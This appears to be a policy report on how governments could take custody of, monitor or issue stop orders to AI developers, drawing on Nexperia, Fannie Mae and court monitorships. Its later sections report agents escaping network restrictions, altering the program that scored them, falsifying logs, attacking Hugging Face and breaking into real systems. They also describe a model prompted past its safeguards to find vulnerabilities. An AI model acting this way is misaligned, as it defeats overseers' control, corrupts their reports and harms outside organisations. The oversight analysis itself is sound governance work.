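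In February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement at Nexperia and kept the share transfer in place in the meantime, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). By then the custodians had lost practical control of the Chinese operations. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), and by September the Chinese unit had rebuilt its own supply chain. An AI developer's foreign subsidiary could likewise keep working while a custodian controlled its parent, if it had a copy of the weights and enough computers.

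The two countries' courts are now giving conflicting orders. On November 2, 2026, a court in Dongguan barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of about $15,000 a day if they disobey, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech to use that ruling to obstruct the custodians. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech reported that most of its obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. The example firm earns the €300 million maximum in about four days, so a capped fine might not make a large AI developer obey.

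The November ruling also lets the custodians look for outside investors. They say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Wingtech says the custodians proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. It plans to appeal. The custodians argue that returning control to Wingtech could endanger Nexperia's operations because of other countries' export controls. As with Rosneft's subsidiaries, outside rules have made the custody harder to end.

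### What a renewable time limit does

| Custody | Limit set at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General Aniline and Film | None | Sold after 23 years |
| Rosneft's German subsidiaries | Six months, renewable | Six renewals, then no limit; more than four years so far |
| Nexperia, minister's order | One year | Suspended after 50 days |
| Nexperia, court measures | The length of the proceedings | More than a year so far |

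The German government had to reconsider the trusteeship every six months, but it was deciding whether to extend its own power. An extension was easy to predict as long as Rosneft was Russian and Germany needed fuel. The renewals still had some value, because each one gave Rosneft a new order to challenge and a deadline by which to offer a sale.

The draft mandate for AI models makes renewal harder, since a court would have to see fresh evidence every 180 days. A freeze as long as GAF's custody would need 46 renewals. Judges might start to approve them routinely too, especially if the evidence was secret and no one else could test the model. The law could require an independent expert to argue for ending the freeze at every hearing, and could require the government to show what it had done since the previous hearing to make it possible to end the freeze safely.

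Short periods also have a drawback during a freeze. Employees hoping for development to resume would have a new date to wait for every six months, and a partner with a hidden copy of the weights would have more reason to keep it. A longer first period, perhaps a year, might reduce this problem without removing the review.

The minister's order at Nexperia had a firmer limit. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* gives one year as the maximum, so even the suspended order should have run out by the end of September 2026. But its expiry did not return Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's measures had a separate legal basis and no fixed end date. A time limit in an AI custody law would therefore have to cover every order that denies the owners control, including any a court makes in a related case.

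## Keeping the custodian from using the company for other ends

Congress told wartime custodians to put seized companies to use. It gave FHFA no such instruction in 2008, but Congress and administrations of both parties have since used Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to help homeowners, pay for a tax cut, bring in revenue and push down mortgage rates.

### Mortgage relief and a payroll tax cut

In February 2009, five months after the takeover, the Obama administration announced a $75 billion program to lower monthly payments for borrowers close to default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were to pay about $25 billion of this for loans they owned or guaranteed, and Fannie Mae also ran the program for the Treasury. FHFA relied on its powers as conservator and argued that fewer defaults would reduce the companies' own losses. The relief probably did little to prolong the conservatorship, since the companies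 were losing far more on loans that had already gone bad.

The next use, in December 2011, was to fund a two-month extension of a payroll tax cut, which had nothing to do with mortgages. Congress paid for it by raising the guarantee fee, which the companies charge to cover losses when borrowers default. The fee rose by at least a tenth of a percentage point, or about $300 a year on a $300,000 loan, and the extra money went straight to the Treasury. Congress's budget office expected the increase to raise about $36 billion over ten years.

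The increase was based on an act of Congress, so it did not depend on the conservatorship. But the federal budget now relied on the two companies' business, which gave Congress another reason to be careful about changing that business. The increase was due to end in 2021, but Congress extended it to 2032 to help pay for an infrastructure law.

### The profit sweep

Before the 2012 amendment, the companies owed the Treasury a fixed dividend of about $19 billion a year. In 2013, the first year of the sweep, they paid about $130 billion, partly because an accounting change had raised their net worth. Over four years they paid at least $124 billion more than the old terms required.

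FHFA and the Treasury treated the amendment as an ordinary change to a financing contract. The courts let it stand, but Asianet Newsable reported that in July 2026 an appeals court upheld the damages awarded to the shareholders.

The sweep did more than any other policy use to prevent an exit. The Treasury intended this, and said at the time that it would not let the companies return to the market in their old form. By mid-2026 their combined net worth was still only about $194 billion, half of the Treasury's $388 billion claim, according to Fannie Mae (2026) and Freddie Mac (2026).

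### The orders of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, FHFA withdrew its guidance to the companies on unfair and deceptive practices, and it later reduced their affordable-housing duties for 2026 to 2028, according to Legis1. Neither change had a dollar figure attached. FHFA made both on its own authority, since Congress had passed no comprehensive reform, and a later director could reverse them just as easily.

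On January 8, 2026, President Trump announced on social media that he was directing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Fannie, Freddie to Buy $200 Billion of Mortgage Debt* (2026). Large purchases raise the price of the bonds, which lowers mortgage rates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that the aim was to offset the Federal Reserve's policy, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing-Finance Reform*.

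FHFA had limited each company to $40 billion of these bonds. Four days after the announcement, it raised each company's limit to $225 billion in an unpublished email. Slodysko (2026), in *From $40 billion to $225 billion*, reported that this reversed nearly two decades of bipartisan agreement that the companies should hold fewer bonds. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said the email only gave the companies "legal flexibility" and that they would not buy more than $200 billion.

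The companies' agreements with the Treasury also cap each one's holdings of mortgages and bonds at $225 billion. Morgan Stanley estimated that this left room for about $179 billion more, less than Trump had ordered, HousingWire reported. But the Treasury could agree to raise the cap. By the end of June the companies held $313 billion between them, $131 billion more than a year earlier, according to figures in Sinnock (2026), in *How much are the GSEs’ retained portfolios growing?*

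Mortgage rates fell to about 6% just after the order. By late October they were at 7.32%, according to RISMedia's *Mortgage Mix* (2026). The war with Iran had pushed rates up in the meantime, so the rise does not prove that the purchases failed.

The order has probably made it harder for the companies to leave conservatorship. JPMorgan economist Joseph Lupton warned that the purchases added risk and could delay the companies' release, according to Bloomberg's *Fannie, Freddie Stock Woes Deepen as IPO Questions Mount*. Bessent said in October that any change in ownership must not widen the gap between mortgage rates and the government's borrowing costs. It is hard to release the companies on those terms while they are buying bonds to narrow that gap.

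Trump gave FHFA more tasks on October 22, including a pilot program to cancel mortgage insurance that borrowers no longer need. According to the National Law Review, the order directs Pulte to act if he finds that doing so is in the best interests of the companies or FHFA, and of the public. This wording is close to the language that the Supreme Court read broadly in *Collins*.

### The case for using the companies

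Defenders of these policies can point out that Congress chartered the companies for a public purpose, which was to ensure a stable supply of mortgage credit nationwide, according to CBO's *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget*. Taxpayers also rescued them with about $191 billion and would have to help again in another crash, so it seems fair for the public to get cheaper mortgages or a share of the profits in return.

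This is a good defense of the mortgage relief and a reasonable one of some kind of profit-sharing, but a poor one of the guarantee-fee increase, which made home buyers pay for a tax cut.

The defense applies less well to AI developers, which have no federal charter to serve the public and have not needed a rescue. But if the Treasury paid $700 million a year to keep the example firm frozen, officials could say that taxpayers deserved something in return.

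### Requests an AI custodian would face

A custodian who held the example firm's best model would soon receive requests to run it. The military might want to use it to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and an intelligence agency might want to use it to sort intercepted messages. During an epidemic, a health agency might ask for a few weeks of help with vaccine research, which would be the hardest request to refuse. Each agency that got access would have a reason to oppose switching the model off, and would probably soon ask for a better model.

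The Treasury would ask for money. A sweep like the one in 2012 could give it up to $12 billion a year, the amount the firm would save by ending its training contracts. But if revenue shrank by a quarter each year, the payment would fall to $4.5 billion in the first year and to nothing in the second. Officials who had counted on the money would then want the firm to train a new model.

Misuse would also be harder to notice at an AI company than at the mortgage companies, whose bond holdings appear in monthly reports. An agency could run a copied model in a secure building for a weekend without leaving a public trace.

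The custodian would also have the firm's customer records. Pulte has used FHFA's investigative powers to accuse Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). One of them was Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who denies the accusation. What people type into an AI model can be far more revealing than a mortgage application, so a ban on using the models should also cover these records.

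### Proposals for public AI companies

Under some proposals, the state would take over AI companies in order to put them to public use. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan from the policy group New Consensus, would put failing AI companies into a conservatorship modeled on the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government would take all the shares and turn a leading developer into a public research institute. The institute would study safety, build openly available models, give academic and nonprofit researchers access to the developer's old weights under safety rules, and license some of its technology for income.

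The plan would prevent a bankruptcy auction that could send weights to a foreign buyer. It would also remove the pressure to release products before testing them. But it would not halt development, because the conservator would have to keep services running and the institute would build new models. A new agency could also forbid the deletion of weights, even where a company's own rules or contracts required deletion. A state that wanted to destroy a dangerous model would first have to change the law.

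New Consensus would also turn failed data centers into a public computing service for universities, startups and government agencies. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, has similarly proposed that the government buy stranded data centers for a public cloud. A plan that covers only computers would not affect the custodian's sealed weights, but it could give other developers more computing power for training.

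Other proposals would give the state shares without control. SAN reported that in July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a plan to give the government 5% of the company, worth nearly $43 billion, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted competitors to contribute the same share to a public fund. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take a one-time 50% stake, paid in stock, in every AI company with more than $200 million in annual revenue.

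### Whether a stake makes the state less willing to stop

Critics say that a government with shares in an AI developer would hesitate to hold back the developer's models. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the anonymous newsletter Scenarica, makes this argument in the most detail. A government that owns part of a bank or a carmaker mostly wants a healthy company, both as owner and as regulator. With AI, the regulator may need to delay a valuable product. If a six-month delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and the stake's manager would have a duty to object. Under Sanders's bill, the loss would be ten times as large.

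A supporter of public stakes could reply that the government already gains when companies grow, because it taxes their profits. The government would also bear much of the cost of a disaster, while private shareholders mostly would not. Sanders's bill would give the public half the votes, according to SAN, and the public could use them to slow a company down. A $4.3 billion paper loss is also small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year.

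The history of the mortgage companies suggests that regular income matters more than the value of shares. Ending the guarantee-fee increase would have caused a shortfall in that year's budget, unlike a fall in the share price, and Congress extended the increase. By that standard, a 5% stake that paid no dividends would be a fairly weak reason to keep a model running, while a yearly payment to every household, which some of these plans propose, would be a strong one.

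Scenarica prefers a tax on AI companies, which Anthropic has suggested, because it thinks a state that collects taxes can still say no. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also favors broad taxes or general rules over public ownership, mainly to protect competition. But a special tax on AI would create much the same problem if the budget came to depend on it.

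### Safeguards against misuse

Five safeguards could make it harder for a custodian to use an AI company for other ends. The mortgage companies' history gives a rough idea of how well each would work.

| Safeguard | What it would probably have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban on use | The profit sweep and the 2026 bond purchases | The 2011 fee increase, which Congress passed itself |
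| Split keys, or several approvals for each order | The email that raised the bond limits | The sweep, if FHFA and the Treasury held enough of the votes |
| Independent custodian | The 2026 bond purchases | The sweep |
| Expiry after two years | The sweep and the bond purchases | The mortgage relief of 2009 |
| Published logs | Nothing by itself, though the email would have come out sooner | The sweep and the bond purchases, which the government announced |

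A ban on using the company for other ends does little unless someone can enforce it. Federal law bars FHFA's director from holding any office at Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, but KIOS reported that the director, Pulte, made himself chairman of both. FHFA says he had the authority. Simon Johnson, an economist whom Pulte removed from one of the boards, considers the move legally dubious. An AI law should therefore say who may sue over a forbidden use and exempt those lawsuits from any bar on injunctions.

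Split keys work without a lawsuit. If running a sealed model takes three of five keyholders, no more than two should answer to the president, so that the government could not run it alone. The keys would not stop the government from using released models that stay in service during a development freeze, since any agency could use those as a customer.

Independence has a mixed record. In July 2012, FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, refused a Treasury request to let the companies forgive part of what some borrowers owed. Less than three weeks later, he agreed to the profit sweep. He probably judged both questions by what would protect taxpayers, which would explain why he resisted the Treasury when it wanted to spend money but not when it wanted to collect the companies' profits.

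FHFA has since lost even that limited independence from the White House. Pulte, the official in charge of the two companies, also became acting director of national intelligence, which put him over the CIA and the National Security Agency, according to Delouya (2026), in *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*. An AI law should bar the custodian from holding any other government post and keep defense, intelligence and Treasury officials out of the job. A court-appointed custodian would be safer still, because the president could not dismiss one who refused to run a model.

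An expiry date helps limit a use that grows over years, as the sweep did, but it does little to stop an agency that needs the model for only a week. Expiry dates also tend to be extended when money depends on them, as happened with the guarantee fee.

Logs would be more useful for AI than for the mortgage companies, because the most tempting uses would be secret. In a full freeze, the log should show only court-approved tests, so any unexplained entry would be a warning. Inspectors could compare the log with the cloud providers' computing records. If an agency claimed that a run was classified, the law could still require the custodian to publish its date and length. In a development freeze, the log would be much less helpful, because a government task could look like any other customer's request.

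None of the five safeguards deals directly with money. Congress could add a rule that forbids the Treasury to take any dividend, fee or license payment from a company while its models are in custody, and that sets aside any surplus for the owners. This rule would have blocked the sweep and, unless Congress made an exception, the fee increase.

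## Monitors and stop orders instead of a takeover

A government can also leave an AI developer's managers in charge and use a monitor or a stop order. Because the government never takes control of the company, nobody can misuse that control. Both tools cost less than a takeover and are easier to reverse, but they depend much more on the managers' cooperation.

### What a court-appointed monitor can do

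A judge usually appoints a monitor after a company has lost or settled a case. The judge's order defines what the monitor may do, typically inspect documents and computer systems and interview staff, and how often the monitor must report. The monitor can't punish anyone. If the company refuses a request, the monitor or the other side in the lawsuit tells the judge, who can order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it still refuses.

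Fines for contempt can grow quickly. In 1988, a judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, $100 for its first day of defying a housing order and doubled the fine each day. An appeals court capped it at $1 million a day, and the city gave in within weeks. If a fine against the example firm started at $1 million and doubled daily, it would exceed the firm's daily revenue of $82 million on the eighth day. Most boards would give in before then, but someone could copy the weights before the board did, since copying them could take less than half an hour.

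A court-appointed monitor changed Apple's conduct despite the company's resistance. In 2013, Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, and appointed Michael Bromwich to monitor its antitrust compliance for two years. Apple objected to his fees, which came to about $138,000 for the first two weeks, and tried to have him removed. An appeals court let him continue, but only to check whether Apple had suitable antitrust policies and taught them to its staff, not to investigate whether employees were breaking the law. In 2015 the Justice Department agreed to let the monitorship end on time. It complained that Apple had never really cooperated, but accepted that the company now had meaningful policies and training.

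A monitor with such narrow powers could read an AI developer's safety policy but not inspect its training runs. The Google search case is a better model for technical work. In September 2025, a federal judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and set up a technical committee to help the government enforce the order. Its members are experts in fields such as software engineering, AI and data security, and they can see Google's source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. The committee advises the government, which must still go back to the judge if Google disobeys.

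The monitorship of New York City's jails failed. It began in 2015, after a lawsuit over violence by guards. The monitor, Steve Martin, had wide access to records and staff and published dozens of critical reports. In November 2024, Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt and found that the jails had become more dangerous since he started. The following May, after nearly ten years of monitoring, she decided on what was effectively a receivership, in which an outside manager who answered to her would take over many of the jail commissioner's powers.

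At the example firm, a monitor could check a development freeze by examining computing jobs. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 jobs a day and the monitor picks 50 at random. A forbidden job would have a 95% chance of escaping examination on any one day, but only about a one-in-five chance of escaping it for 30 days. A large training run would be easier to find because it uses so many computers. These odds hold only if the monitor has a complete list of jobs and can recognize a forbidden one, so the judge's order should also give the monitor the cloud providers' records.

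### Why Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not act

Bank supervisors can see as much as a monitor and can also act without first asking a judge. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve published that number the next month in a review of its own supervision.

The review gave several reasons for the delay. The bank had tripled in size in two years, and supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it had become. Its growth also moved it to a different supervisory team, which took time to form its own view. Staff told the reviewers that a policy change had pressured them to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Supervisors began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed.

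Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar failure in Switzerland, where the financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that AI oversight has the same gap between discovering a risk and acting on it. He proposes that developers and outside testers send reports to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert groups that already have response plans. If a model crossed a threshold declared in advance, the controls on it would tighten automatically. He would start with a voluntary pilot, because neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI testing center has a mandate to require incident reports or enforce a response.

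A law on AI monitors could set a deadline for the same purpose. For example, any finding a monitor classed as urgent could go to a judge automatically if the company had not fixed the problem within 30 days. A monitor who wanted to avoid conflict might then class fewer findings as urgent, so somebody else would need to review the monitor's classifications.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have often lacked the access that bank supervisors routinely have. In May 2026, Apollo Research warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify developers' claims about the risk of losing control of their models.

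On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues still described Anthropic's access as a promise, and it is unclear whether any evaluator has since started work at either company on these terms.

Neither commitment is known to let an evaluator stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI developer that had said who outside the company could do so. Amodei cited bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank does not control its supervisor's pay, and that the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order.

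They propose putting a team with those advantages inside each developer. The developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the team. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could block three things:

- starting a training run above a published computing threshold
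- releasing a model above a published capability level
- letting agents operate outside an isolated test environment

The proposal would start with voluntary publication, followed by a contract and then legislation. Each developer would publish who inside it can stop work, and how long it takes to build and to check each new model. The contract would create the power to stop work, and would take effect only once an agreed number of developers had signed, so that no company had to slow down alone. It would include a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a fast appeal.

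The contract stage is weak because a developer that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. They hope that investors, insurers and cloud providers would refuse to deal with a company that did this. The listed powers are also narrower than a development freeze, because they cover the start of a training run but not a run already under way. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

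### The stop order of June 2026

The order against Anthropic tested whether a government could quickly stop an AI system without replacing anyone. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Amazon's researchers then found they could prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

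According to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license to export or transfer either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

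Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies three times, most recently in 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover remote access.

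The government could argue that remote access gives away the technology, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that similar reasoning already fails under the rules for ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer could work out some of its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks it applies best to the model weights. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

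On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, and allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers," CNA reported.

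The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it blocked harmless requests more often too. The company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

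It is hard to say how much danger the order averted. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was the company under investigation, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence to compare with its account.

### What the order left running

The June order did not stop development. Lutnick restricted who could receive two finished models, but he did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, and the company's other models stayed in service. Anthropic trained the new filter while the order was in force. It released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Most of that model's training had probably finished before June 12, but the release shows that the company's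 work continued.

The order may have slowed some of that work, because foreign employees could not use the two models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. Mayer Brown adds that, on a broad reading of the order, a developer might need licenses for foreign employees who build or maintain its AI systems. A government could use that reading to obstruct a project, but American employees could keep working on it.

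The weights also stayed with Anthropic, under the same managers, so the order was closer to a product recall than to either kind of freeze. The models went offline worldwide within hours, but that speed came from Anthropic's decision to comply, and the government had no inspector inside the company to check what it did with the models afterwards.

### OpenAI's pauses and the agent incidents

OpenAI's own pauses reached further into development than the June order did. They followed a series of incidents between May and July, when agents in OpenAI's training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and altered the program that scored them. The agents also falsified their activity logs and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the July attack on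 Hugging Face, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026).

Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, write that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An embedded evaluator might have recognized the problem sooner, though the engineers had full access and still missed it.

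In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, an agent in training bypassed an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

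| | June order | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce secretary | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What prompted it | A way around a model's safeguards | The July attack | An agent's escape past a filter, or the probing of government sites |
| What stopped | Access to two released models | Some training | Training, testing and use with tools, for the most capable models |
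| Who could end it | Commerce secretary | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Because a company's managers know their own systems, they can stop the right work. But OpenAI decided what its pauses covered and when it was safe to resume, and no outsider had the power to keep the pauses in place.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found four cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said that officials had told Anthropic to help repair the affected systems. The government would learn of such cases sooner under the mandatory incident reporting that his task force is considering, but reporting alone would not let it stop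 the work.

### When each tool is enough

| Tool | Enough when | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Managers have agreed to stop, and a breach would do its harm slowly | The company refuses access, its records don't match the cloud providers', or urgent findings stay open |
| Embedded evaluator with power to stop | The danger comes from a planned step, such as a release | The company overrides a stop, leaves the contract or moves the work |
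| Stop order | Managers can switch the system off, and outsiders can confirm it | Stopped jobs restart, or nobody can explain some of the computing |

Stop orders and monitors work better together than alone. In a development freeze at the example firm, a stop order would specify what the managers must end, and a monitor would check that they had ended it. A monitoring team of 30 specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $30 million a year, or about nine hours of the firm's revenue. The firm would keep its managers, so the government would not have to find people who could run it.

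A single sign of failure would not always justify a takeover. If a training job restarted once, a software fault might have caused it, and the managers might stop it within minutes. If the managers ignored an order, the government could try having the cloud providers shut off the training computers before resorting to custody.

The case for custody is much stronger if the managers deceive the monitor, because every other tool depends on information the managers provide. It is also strong if they secretly copy the weights or move them abroad. A judge could fine the firm for this, but only someone with control of its accounts and keys could secure the remaining copies.

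If managers want to stop their agents but can't, appointing a custodian may not help, because the custodian would probably rely on the same engineers and have no better way to stop the agents. OpenAI's managers did act once they understood what was happening, so replacing them might have delayed the response. Custody would help if the managers were concealing the problem, refusing outside help, or repeatedly restarting the agents before anyone had repaired the controls.

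A shortage of money can also make custody necessary. A stop order leaves the company responsible for guarding its models, but it may cut off the revenue that pays the security staff. If the company ran out of cash and those staff began to leave, the government would need someone else to take charge of the weights, even if the managers had obeyed every order.
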